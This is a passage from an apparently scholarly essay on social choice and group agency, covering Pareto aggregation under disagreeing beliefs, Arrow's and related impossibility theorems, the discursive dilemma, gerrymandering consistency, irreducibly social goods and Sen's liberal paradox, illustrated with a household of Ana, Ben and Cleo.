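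Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to destroy it. The rest cherish it and expect the bridge to make life only slightly more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this as a case for funding it, because an outside observer needs reasons to prefer one option. The fact that people prefer it is not a reason, and the reasons they have contradict each other.

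The same thing can happen when a group chooses its own rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with them. They unanimously adopt a two-thirds majority rule because each side expects to win under it.

The robot's cake example illustrates the case against such agreements. The first owner gains from the bet only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and the second only if it is below one-third. No probability makes the bet good for both, so an observer with any single estimate of the chance of red must conclude that at least one owner is making a mistake. A fixed-weight robot that refuses to settle the bet protects that owner.

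Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options whose odds everyone agrees on. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group of expected utility maximisers satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Making all the weights positive requires further conditions.

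Surprisingly, a condition about events whose odds the members agree on also determines what the group believes about events whose odds they dispute. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 50%. The proof builds on cases like this to show that the group's probability for any event must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update its beliefs correctly on new evidence, and finds that it must then combine the members' beliefs geometrically instead of averaging them.

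Mongin considers a similar restriction, under which unanimity binds the group only when its members agree on both the relevant probabilities and the relevant utilities. This avoids the impossibility theorem, but he doubts that even agreement about probabilities should always bind the group. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly even. Mongin notes that the problem disappears here if Ana and Ben hear each other's answers, because each can then make the same inference.

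These arguments all concern what an outsider should endorse. Gilboa and colleagues say they object only to using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel itself. But Ana and Ben are not outsiders, and if they are deciding whether to hand their choices over to a merged agent, each will judge the offer by their own forecast. An agent that weights them equally and averages their forecasts to 50% might split the cake, which each values at 0.5, instead of letting them take a bet that each values at 0.9. A planner can still construct one agent from people with different beliefs by restricting the Pareto condition, but those people would have reason to reject that agent.

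### Leaving some comparisons open

The theorems about Ana and Ben assume that the group has complete preferences and a precise probability for everything. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model that relaxes both assumptions. In his model, an agent has one utility function and a set of probabilities that it considers plausible. It ranks one plan at least as high as another only if the plan does at least as well under every probability in the set. If one plan does better under some probabilities and worse under others, the agent leaves the two unranked.

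In 2016, Eric Danan and colleagues applied the Pareto condition to groups of agents with imprecise beliefs. They assumed that for each member there is some pair of outcomes that only that member cares about. The group's utility function then has to be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its set of probabilities has to lie inside the set of every member who has a positive weight. If Ana considers anything from 40% to 90% plausible for rain, and Ben anything from 10% to 60%, a group that gives both of them positive weight must stay between 40% and 60%. If Ana is certain of 90% and Ben of 10%, their sets don't overlap, so the group can't give both of them positive weight, even if its own beliefs are imprecise.

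The overlap removes the reason to bet. At 50%, which both consider plausible, the rain bet is worth half a cake to each of them, the same as an equal split. So if arranging the bet takes any effort, neither can say it is better than splitting the cake equally.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, asks whether a group can respect its members' preferences more easily if beliefs come in degrees of plausibility. Each agent assigns every probability distribution p a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and higher for less plausible ones. Plan f is at least as good as plan g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus c(p) is at least the expected utility of g. An implausible distribution therefore counts against a plan only if the plan does much worse than the alternative under it. These preferences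 may violate completeness, transitivity and independence, so the group has much more freedom than an expected utility maximiser.

The impossibility remains. Nakamura proves that the Pareto condition still makes the group's utility function a weighted sum, and that the group's penalty for each distribution must be at least as large as every member's penalty multiplied by that member's weight. Some distribution must have a penalty of zero for the group, so it must also have a penalty of zero for every member with a positive weight, which means that each of them finds it most plausible. The group therefore has to ignore someone unless all the members share a most plausible distribution. If Ana finds 50% most plausible and Ben finds 51% most plausible, one of them must have a weight of zero, however reasonable each finds the other's figure. They would still accept a small enough bet, because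 the penalties for less plausible distributions outweigh the small losses expected under them. Nakamura notes that an earlier theorem about markets has the same condition. When the total to be shared is certain, people with comparable beliefs can reach an efficient allocation without betting only if they share a most plausible distribution.

A group with incomplete preferences also has to decide how to treat members who withhold judgement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a rule they call Pareto\*, under which the group must not find X at least as good as Y if no member does. When preferences are complete, this is the ordinary Pareto condition for strict preferences, but when they are incomplete, it also takes account of members who can't decide.

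Their example, with Ana and Ben as the two politicians, concerns a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ana and −70 to Ben, and in the other, it is worth −70 to Ana and 30 to Ben. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the first state. At 80% the reform is worth 10 to Ana, and at 20% it is worth 10 to Ben, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. By Pareto\*, the group can't say so either. But their utilities from the reform sum to −40 in both states, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

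Kurata and Nakamura prove that this conflict is general. Under Pareto\*, several members can have positive weights only if they all hold the same single probability distribution. Otherwise one member's utility function becomes the group's, even if everyone has the same set of plausible distributions. This is more restrictive than the result Danan and colleagues found for the ordinary Pareto condition, which requires only that the members have one plausible distribution in common.

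They again blame spurious unanimity, since Ana and Ben rely on different probabilities from the set they share. If Pareto\* applies only where the members' tastes agree, every member can count. Then, for any choice of one plausible distribution from each member, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those chosen. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both Ana and Ben in the first state and −70 in the second. Ana considers 60% to 80% plausible for the first state, while Ben considers 20% to 30% plausible. The group may not rely on 80% alone, because that would make the reform look good when neither of them thinks it is. Its set must include a figure between 30% and 60%. This rule is workable for pooling opinions about a shared goal, but it doesn't apply to the rain bet, where Ana and Ben want different things.

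In all these models the group still has a single utility function, and only its probabilities are imprecise. Ana and Ben could give up the single utility function too, and rank one plan above another only when both of them do, each by their own beliefs and utilities. That ranking is transitive, satisfies independence and the Pareto condition, and puts the rain bet above an equal split. Neither of them is a dictator, and no single utility function produces the ranking, even with a set of probabilities. But it ranks neither the rain bet nor giving Ana the whole cake above the other, so they would still need a way to choose between plans when they disagree.

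## How voting trades consistency against the power of single members

Groups often vote when their members disagree. In a group of two, majority voting still leaves each person with a veto, because a majority requires both of them. Suppose Ben's sister Cleo moves in with the couple and the three of them choose a home by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
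| Ana | Coast | Hills | Town |
| Ben | Hills | Town | Coast |
| Cleo | Town | Coast | Hills |

Ana and Cleo prefer the coast to the hills, Ana and Ben prefer the hills to town, and Ben and Cleo prefer town to the coast, so each home loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Each member has a consistent ranking, but together they are in the position of Gustafsson's professor. Someone could charge them a small fee for each move from the coast to town, from town to the hills, and from the hills back to the coast, and a majority would approve every move. A household that votes on each offer as it comes therefore fails even the weakest standard of coherence, which Ana and Ben met when each had a veto.

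### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one voting method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could avoid it. Arrow considered rules that take a ranking from each member, with ties allowed, and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a rule:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' rankings.
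2. Social ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
3. Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.
5. No dictator: there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of members, no rule satisfies all five.

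Some well-known voting methods break the independence condition. The Borda count, for example, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. In the table, every home gets three points. If Ben moves town from second place to last, the coast gets four points and the hills still get three. The group now prefers the coast to the hills, although nobody has changed their mind about those two homes.

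A standard proof of the theorem also relies on Condorcet's cycle. A set of members is decisive if the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other members want. By the Pareto condition, the whole household is decisive. Suppose Ana and Cleo are decisive as a pair, and each member ranks the options as in the table.

1. Ana and Cleo both prefer the coast to the hills, so the group does too.
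2. Town must have a place in the group's ranking. If it is below the coast, Ana has got her way on that pair against both of the others.
3. If town is level with the coast or above it, then by transitivity it is above the hills. In that case Cleo has got her way on town and the hills against both of the others.

By independence, whoever wins here would still win however anyone ranked the third home. A further argument from transitivity and the Pareto condition extends this power to every pair of options. Any decisive set of two or more members therefore contains a smaller one, and repeating this step in a finite group leaves a single decisive member. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) works in the opposite direction, showing that a rule that meets the other four conditions must, for some combination of rankings, produce a loop like the household's,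 though some links may be ties.

A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig is always in the majority, so the group always shares his strict preferences, even though he only copies the others. Arrow's theorem rules out this harmless case by requiring the voting rule to handle every combination of rankings, including those in which the dictator disagrees with everyone else. Drawing one member's ballot at random would divide the dictator's power equally among the members, but the group's ranking would then change from one draw to the next.

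Cycles also require members to disagree in particular ways. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all agreed that the hills were not the worst of the three homes, majority voting could not produce a cycle. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, don't think this helps a group that is choosing its rules, because no democratic body could adopt a constitution that discards everyone's votes when they don't fit a pattern. Weakening the Pareto condition helps little either. Suppose we require only that, for any two options, some combination of members' rankings makes the group prefer the first to the second. The group must then have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a member whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

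Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids the theorem by using information that rankings leave out. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so the rules in the theorem receive only each member's ranking of the options. Holliday and Kelley note that giving a rule the members' utility functions would not help as long as the zero and the unit of each scale remain arbitrary. Setting each member's worst home to 0 and best home to 1 would fix the scales, but it breaks independence. If Ana found a castle she liked ten times as much as the coast, with town still at 0, the coast would fall from 1 to 0.1 on her scale, and her preference for the coast over town would count a tenth as much as before.

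Ana and Ben's veto rule satisfies independence and the Pareto condition without a dictator, so it must violate social ordering. Holliday and Kelley show that a dictator follows even if social ordering is replaced with a weaker requirement, that if the group does not prefer x to y and does not prefer y to z, then it does not prefer x to z. The veto rule must therefore violate this requirement too. As a couple, Ana and Ben do not prefer the hills to the coast, or the coast to town, but they do prefer the hills to town.

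### Oligarchies and vetoes

The mildest way to relax social ordering is to require transitivity only of strict preferences. The group may then rank the coast level with both the hills and town while strictly preferring the hills to town. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969–70, Gibbard (2014) kept complete preferences and the rest of Arrow's conditions, and proved that every such rule is a "liberum veto oligarchy", a name that recalls the old Polish parliament, where any deputy could block a decision. Under such a rule, a unique set of members, the oligarchs, decides every pair of options on which they all agree, whatever the other members want. If two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences between two options, the group is indifferent between them.

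A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If Ana and Ben are both oligarchs, the group prefers the hills to town and ranks the coast as tied with each. If Cleo becomes an oligarch too, all three homes tie, because at least one oligarch objects to any strict preference. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) quotes Gibbard's verdict that this is "a terrible way to govern a large group". A few oligarchs can ignore everyone else, but adding more makes agreement rare.

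A group could instead keep transitivity for ties as well and give up completeness. The economist John Weymark showed in 1984 that this also produces an oligarchy, but when the oligarchs disagree about two options, the group leaves them unranked instead of tied. This is safer than a tie if the group keeps its current option whenever it can't rank an alternative against it, but the same members can block the group either way.

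Duddy and Piggins try to soften the veto by letting a group's preferences come in degrees. If two of three members prefer the coast to the hills, the group prefers it to degree 2/3. A single dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. Whether this is compatible with Arrow's other conditions depends on how one defines transitivity for degrees. A household that has to sign a lease would still need a cut-off degree at which it moves, and different cut-offs amount to different ordinary voting rules.

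A group's strict preferences don't have to be transitive for it to have an option that nothing beats. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains that, when the number of options is finite, the absence of cycles is necessary and sufficient for such an option to exist. Holliday and Kelley mention a supermajority rule that prevents cycles. With m options, the group strictly prefers one option to another only if more than (m − 1)/m of the members who have a preference between them agree. With three homes, that means more than two-thirds. A cycle of three homes would need three such majorities, each with fewer than a third of the members against it. Some member would then have to belong to all three majorities, which would require a cycle in that member's own ranking.

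Suppose a fourth person, Dan, joins the household. With three homes to choose from, three votes out of four are enough, so nobody has a veto. If a fourth home comes on the market, the threshold rises to more than three-quarters, so all four people must agree, which gives each of them a veto.

Blau and Deb (1977) proved in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* that other rules face the same problem. Their theorem assumes independence, the absence of cycles, neutrality (the rule treats all options alike) and monotonicity (extra support never hurts an option). If there are at least as many options as members, some member can veto any strict preference of the group. If a larger group is divided into no more blocs than there are options, at least one bloc has a veto.

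The original household of Ana, Ben and Cleo shows why. Suppose that none of them has a veto. Then the group overrules each member in at least one case. By monotonicity, the other two could overrule that member in that case by acting together, and by neutrality they could do the same on any pair of homes. So any two members can always overrule the third, which brings back majority voting and Condorcet's cycle.

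*Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) restates a similar result that Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein found in 1972. The result assumes no cycles, independence, the Pareto condition and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if the group finds x at least as good as y, and one member then shifts towards x while nobody shifts towards y, the group must strictly prefer x. Together these conditions imply that some member has a veto over every pair. Large groups can avoid this veto with the supermajority rule because it isn't positively responsive. Under this rule, if a hundred people split evenly over two of three options, the group remains undecided when one person changes sides.

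In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) dropped these extra conditions and kept only unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and the absence of cycles. When there are more options than members, some member can still veto at least a critical number of pairs, and the share of pairs this member can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows. Suppose Ana alone decides between the coast and town, while every other choice needs both Ana and Ben. No cycle can arise, because the group can strictly prefer one option to another only if Ana does. Ana can veto all three pairs, and Ben can veto two. If Ben alone decided between the coast and the hills, cycles could return, which is the core of Amartya Sen's paradox about individual rights.

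All these results assume independence, but weakening independence alone does not rule out vetoes. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) recounts a result that requires only that the same votes on a pair of options never lead to opposite strict preferences. Even under this weaker condition, if there are at least four options, a group with a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition must have a member with a veto. To avoid vetoes as well as cycles, a group has to relax both independence and transitivity.

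Holliday and Pacuit's rule, Split Cycle, never produces a cycle and gives nobody a veto. It discards the narrowest majority in every cycle. Suppose that in a housing cooperative, four members share Ana's ranking (coast, hills, town), three share Ben's (hills, town, coast) and two share Cleo's (town, coast, hills). The coast beats the hills by 6 to 3, the hills beat town by 7 to 2, and town beats the coast by 5 to 4. Split Cycle discards town's win over the coast, so nothing beats the coast.

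If the house in the hills had never been for sale, the cooperative would have preferred town to the coast. Holliday and Kelley argue that a good rule should take the other options into account, even though the result can look arbitrary. For example, Ana and Cleo might prefer the coast to the hills while Ben disagrees. If everyone ranks town last, it is reasonable for the coast to win. In Condorcet's cycle, the same two-to-one vote is not enough for the coast to win, because the three homes are in exactly symmetrical positions. A rule that treats all members equally and all options equally must then leave the homes unranked, tie them, or create a cycle.

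Whether the cooperative is exploitable depends on when it votes. If it votes once on the whole list, keeps to the result and stays put whenever neither of two homes beats the other, nobody can lead it round the cycle. If it votes afresh on each pair, the original majorities decide again and it can be money-pumped. Even when voting once protects it from exploitation, the cooperative can't be represented as one agent, because it prefers the coast to the hills and the hills to town but doesn't prefer the coast to town.

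### Buchanan's objection

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan questioned whether Arrow should have required a consistent group ranking. He argued that consistency is a standard for one person's choices, and that Arrow had applied it to a group, which is not a person. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each know what they want, there is no group mind that could be confused about what it wants. Buchanan also saw some merit in voting cycles, because they prevent any one majority from winning permanently.

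Arrow first defended the condition on the grounds that a group's ranking should reflect rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1963 edition of his book gave a different reason, which was that a transitive ranking makes the outcome independent of the path the group takes to reach it. If the household voted on two homes and then put the winner against the third, a transitive ranking would lead to the same choice whichever two it voted on first.

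| First vote | Second vote | Winner if everyone votes for the home they prefer | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast or town | Winner or hills | Hills | Coast |
| Coast or hills | Winner or town | Town | Hills |
| Hills or town | Winner or coast | Coast | Town |

In the first row, town beats the coast and then loses to the hills. Voters who look ahead realise that choosing town in the first round would lead to the hills winning in the second. Ana and Cleo both prefer the coast to the hills, so they vote for the coast and it wins. Foresight changes the winner in every row, but the winner still depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can choose any of the three homes.

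This reply supports less than Arrow needed. The economist Charles Plott defined path independence precisely in 1973 and found that it is enough for preferences to be complete and for strict preference to be transitive. Gibbard's oligarchies meet this requirement, so preventing the agenda from affecting the outcome does not require a ranking that a utility function could represent. Buchanan could add that drawing the order of votes by lot would remove the agenda-setter's power without giving anyone a veto.

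The money pump is a better answer to Buchanan because it does not require treating the group as a person. If the household pays three fees to return to the coast, Ana, Ben and Cleo lose the money. They therefore have a reason to avoid cycles, but not to form a complete and transitive ranking, since the veto rule and the careful version of Split Cycle both protect them from this loss.

### Voting on judgments

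Groups also vote on what is true. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a problem that arises when several judges decide a case together. In a standard version, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
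| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, insists that it differs from Kornhauser and Sager's "doctrinal paradox", in which a court gets different verdicts depending on whether it votes on the issues or on the outcome. In Pettit's dilemma, the majority's judgments contradict each other. List (2012) points out that the dilemma generalises Condorcet's paradox. If we treat "the coast is better than the hills" as a proposition, the household's majorities accept three such propositions that cannot all be true.

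In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that changing the majority threshold would not solve the problem. Their theorem applies to groups of two or more who judge at least two independent propositions and their conjunction. No procedure for combining the members' judgments can meet all four of the following conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of complete and consistent judgments by the members, produce complete and consistent group judgments, and treat all members alike. It must also be systematic, meaning that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

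The court's table proves the theorem for three judges. Under the last two conditions, the court's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. If two judges are enough, the court accepts that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable, which is inconsistent. If two are not enough, then one must be, because the court has to accept either a proposition or its negation. The court then accepts that there was no contract, because Judge 3 does, and that the defendant is liable, because Judge 1 does, which is also inconsistent. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces how later work developed this result into a "canonical theorem". Its best-known form requires only that the group's judgment on each proposition depend on the members' judgments on that proposition alone, and that the group respect unanimity. If the propositions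 are connected closely enough, one member is a dictator.

A court can stay consistent by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict from the results. It can then find a defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree. If liability required three things and each judge denied a different one, the court would find the defendant liable even though all three judges disagreed.

List and Pettit think that many groups must sometimes let their earlier decisions override their present majority if others are to rely on them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo spend their household budget on food and travel, and vote on three questions over a year. Ana and Ben want to keep the total budget as it is. Ana and Cleo want to spend more on food. Ben and Cleo don't want to cut travel. Each of them holds a workable combination of views, but the three majorities are incompatible. If the household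 settles the budget in March and food in June, then in September it must either cut travel against the wishes of Ben and Cleo or go back on an earlier decision. A group that lets its earlier decisions stand in such cases consists only of its members, but List and Pettit conclude that it is an agent in its own right, since one can't work out its view on a question from its members' views on that question.

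The logical part of this argument is sound, but it establishes less independence from the members than the conclusion suggests. The judges' votes on the premises still fully determine the court's verdict. Groups also fairly often hold views that no member holds, since a weighted sum of the members' utilities can rank homes in an order that none of them shares.

The group's view also depends on procedure. If the household had voted on travel first, food second and the budget last, it would have kept its travel spending and raised the budget. This is the agenda problem again, so whoever decides what counts as a premise has the same power as whoever sets the order of votes. A judge who cares mainly about the verdict can exploit the procedure too. If Judge 2 denies that there was a contract, the court finds against liability, as Judge 2 wanted. A finding that every judge rejects is even harder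 to defend, because it breaks the Pareto condition for judgments. The judges have different reasons for rejecting liability, so one could call their unanimity spurious, but each reason would be enough on its own.

List and Pettit's group has one consistent set of judgments, even if no member holds that set, so it is not irreducibly plural in the sense used here. Their argument therefore supports the idea of a single group agent, though they deny that anyone can build one by adding up its members' opinions one question at a time.

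### Aggregating in stages

Large groups usually combine their members' preferences in stages. For example, voters in each district choose a representative, and the representatives then vote in a parliament. In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, Mori (2026) studies whether a rule can give the same result however the members are divided into districts. The rule first produces a ranking for each district. It then replaces each member's ranking with their district's and combines these into a ranking for the whole group. A rule is representatively consistent if this final ranking always matches the one it would produce directly from the members' own rankings.

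Few familiar rules pass this test. Suppose Ana ranks the coast first, the hills second and town third, Cleo ranks them in reverse, and Ben doesn't care where they live. If we scale Ana's and Cleo's utilities from 0 to 1, with the hills halfway, and add them, all three homes tie. But if Ana and Ben form a district, its ranking is Ana's. In the second stage that ranking counts twice and Cleo's counts once, so the coast wins. If Ben is in a district with Cleo instead, town wins, even though Ben has no preference.

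Mori proves that this is unavoidable if the rule must also satisfy weak Pareto, anonymity (it treats all members alike) and neutrality. For rankings, the impossibility holds when there are at least four options and the rule must work for groups of any finite size drawn from an infinite pool of possible members. If the members and the group maximise expected utility, three options are enough. In that case, representative consistency conflicts directly with the stronger Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem, even without anonymity or neutrality.

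Dropping any one condition makes a rule possible. Without anonymity, the members can form a fixed hierarchy, and the highest-ranking member present decides. Without neutrality, a group can put all possible rankings in a fixed order of priority and adopt the first one that any of its members holds. Without the Pareto condition, the group can be indifferent between all options.

With three options or fewer, all four conditions on rankings can be met, but only by two rules. One puts every option that is anybody's favourite in first place, then does the same with the options that remain. The other builds the ranking from the bottom in the same way. In Condorcet's cycle, both rules produce a three-way tie. With only two options, if the stronger Pareto condition replaces weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality, the only possible rules favour one fixed option whenever anyone strictly prefers it. Mori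 suggests thinking of that option as the status quo, which makes the rule a veto like Ana and Ben's.

These results imply that if one builds a merged agent in steps, first merging households, then streets, then towns, the final agent may depend on who merged with whom. This happens only because each district passes on its preferences without a common scale for measuring them. If Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's utilities were comparable, each district could pass on the sum of its members' utilities, and the total would be the same however one drew the districts. Mori notes that earlier work with comparable utilities used a similar consistency condition to derive several utilitarian rules.

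## Goods and rights that a single ranking leaves out

Voting rules and weighted sums both start with what each member wants and then combine those preferences. In "Irreducibly Social Goods", the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that this approach leaves out some goods because they never belonged to any one member. The essay criticizes a way of thinking that is common in economics. Rothfork's course notes on the essay, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, trace this thinking to three assumptions: that consequences alone decide what is right, that only individuals are real, and that every value must belong to some individual.

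1. Many public goods break down into benefits to separate people. National defence protects everyone or no one, but it is good only because it protects Ana, Ben and each of their neighbours.
2. Other things are good because of what they mean, and meaning needs a background. A raised hand is a bid only where people hold auctions.
3. The background belongs to a community. A language is more than the total of what its speakers have said, since every remark already relies on the language.
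4. The background is not a replaceable tool. A neolithic village had too few workers to build a pyramid, but we can imagine ways round that. We can't imagine a way to make a pun without a language.
5. So anyone who values what people do and say within a culture should value the culture for itself. Since it is nobody's separate possession, it is an irreducibly social good.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that whatever is good must be good for someone, so goods for groups are really goods for their members. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, answers that Taylor never denied this. Taylor claims that we can't understand what some goods are worth to people by studying those people one at a time.

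Keba's own objection is to the last step, because culture depends on conditions too. Some cultures see death as a release and others as a defeat, but all of them are interpreting the fact that lives end. If whatever makes a good possible shares in its value, there is as much reason to value such facts as to value culture. A defender of Taylor could reply that a language is part of a conversation, whereas mortality is only something people converse about. That reply is convincing for goods that consist of something people do together, but not for a whole culture.

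### Goods that people can only share

The legal theorist Denise Réaume coined the term "participatory goods" for goods of this narrower kind, as Goemans notes in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*. The test is whether one person's enjoyment depends on other people's. Ana and Ben breathe the same clean air, but Ben's enjoyment of it doesn't add to Ana's. At a party, by contrast, each guest's enjoyment depends on the others'. Jeremy Waldron, who calls such goods communal, argues that nobody can explain what the good cheer at a party is worth to one guest without mentioning what it is worth to all of them together. In *Rights and Participatory Goods*, Morauta (2005) identifies participatory goods with joint activities that take more than one person and have value even if they produce nothing further.

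Taylor's simplest case is a conversation over a garden fence. Ana and a neighbour have both noticed the fine weather, and each may know that the other has. When Ana remarks on it, the weather becomes something they attend to together. Hoipkemier (2018) uses ballroom dancing and ensemble music to explain Taylor's idea of what is good "for us", as opposed to good for me and for you.

Friendship lasts longer than a conversation and requires more of the people in it, since acting like friends isn't enough. A shared language is a mixed case, because conversing in it takes at least two people, but its last surviving speaker could still enjoy its poems alone.

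It is easy to slide between three claims about these goods:

- They need several people in order to exist.
- Their value is not a sum of what they are worth to each person.
- No single utility function can rank them against other things.

A good that needs several people may still have a value that is the sum of its value to each of them. A see-saw needs two children, but the fun may still be one child's fun plus the other's. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, people can have a common culture only together, yet the interests that make it matter can be those of the individuals who share it.

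A function may still be able to rank the good even if the value isn't a sum of individual values. Suppose Ana and Ben can spend an evening talking to each other, or each can spend it with an actor who pretends to be fascinated. Suppose also, implausibly, that they care only about how the evening feels, and each give both versions a 5. Deneulin and Townsend (2007), in *Public Goods, Global Public Goods and the Common Good*, hold that the good life is found in the lives of communities as well as in individual lives. Someone with that view might add 3 points for a real friendship, so that the real conversation scores 13 and the evening with the actors scores 10. The extra points depend on a relation between two people, but this is still an ordinary utility function, and an agent could maximise its expected value.

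The function breaks the Pareto condition. If the actors bring a dessert worth 1 point to Ana and 1 to Ben, both prefer the actors, but the function still puts the real conversation ahead by 13 to 12. This is the kind of separate interest that Harsanyi wanted to keep out of the group's preferences. But most people do care whether their friends are pretending, and if Ana and Ben each give the real conversation 6.5, the plain sum is 13 with no bonus. So Taylor's argument counts against Harsanyi's formula only where a relationship has value that the people in it don't themselves care about.

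A single function still cannot supply the part of the good that has to come from the members themselves. Morauta discusses the view that people enjoy the good of friendship only if they take part willingly. A merged agent's utility function could rank willing friendships above reluctant ones, but the agent could not make a friendship willing by deciding that it should be. Similarly, if it scripted both sides of a conversation, there would be only one speaker. An agent that valued conversation more would therefore have more reason to leave the talking to others.

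Réaume's proposals about rights stay within this limit. A linguistic minority can claim protection and resources from the majority, but it may not force reluctant members to speak the language. Morauta notes that people often do gladly what they are obliged to do, so a duty doesn't rule out willingness. Imposing a duty still doesn't guarantee that people will fulfil it willingly.

Another part of Taylor's argument does challenge the idea of a utility function. As Rothfork explains it, nobody can know what years of physics or music will be worth before doing them, and those years change the person judging their worth. A function fixed in advance has to value the result by standards the person doesn't yet have. But this problem applies to Ana alone as much as to the household, so if it shows that a group has no utility function, it shows that an individual who takes up music has none either.

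The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two views of group rights that bear on whether a group is one agent. On the "corporate" view, a group right belongs to a single entity. On the "collective" view, the members hold it jointly. In a city with dangerous traffic, no single pedestrian's interest in safety could oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might. The pedestrians would then have a right that none of them has alone, without forming a separate entity. The collective view is harder to apply to a football club, because the club's interest in winning may require it to drop one of its members from the team.

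### The liberal paradox

The other complaint against a single ranking is that some decisions belong to particular members. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a tiny amount of such control can conflict with the Pareto condition. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more.

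| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the group's ranking has to respect each person's control over their own reading.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. Prude prefers that nobody does, so the group does too.
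2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. Lewd prefers to read it, so the group puts that above nobody reading it.
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition the group agrees.

The group now ranks every option below another. Sen's theorem generalizes this. If at least two members each have the final say over at least one pair of options, and the rule must accept any combination of rankings and satisfy the Pareto condition, then some combination produces a cycle. The pairs need not overlap. Suppose Ana decides between x and y, and Ben between z and w. Ana's order of preference is w, x, y, z, and Ben's is y, z, w, x. The group puts x above y because Ana does, y above z because both do, z above w because Ben does, and w above x because both do. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's does not assume independence or a transitive group ranking.

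Sen concluded that the Pareto condition is more questionable than it looks. Prude and Lewd agree about who should read the book only because each cares whether the other reads it, and for opposite reasons. Many critics instead challenged the other premise, the liberalism condition. When Hillinger and Lapham published an early critique, Sen replied that they were disputing the definition of liberalism and had not refuted the theorem.

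### Rights as moves

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick offered a different account of rights. If Prude has a right not to read the book, Prude can settle that one feature of the world, and society chooses among the outcomes that remain. The right doesn't place "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it" in a ranking that society then applies. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made the idea precise in 1981 by treating a right as the power to limit the outcome to a certain set. In 1992 the economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura described rights by listing the moves open to each person and the outcome of every combination of moves.

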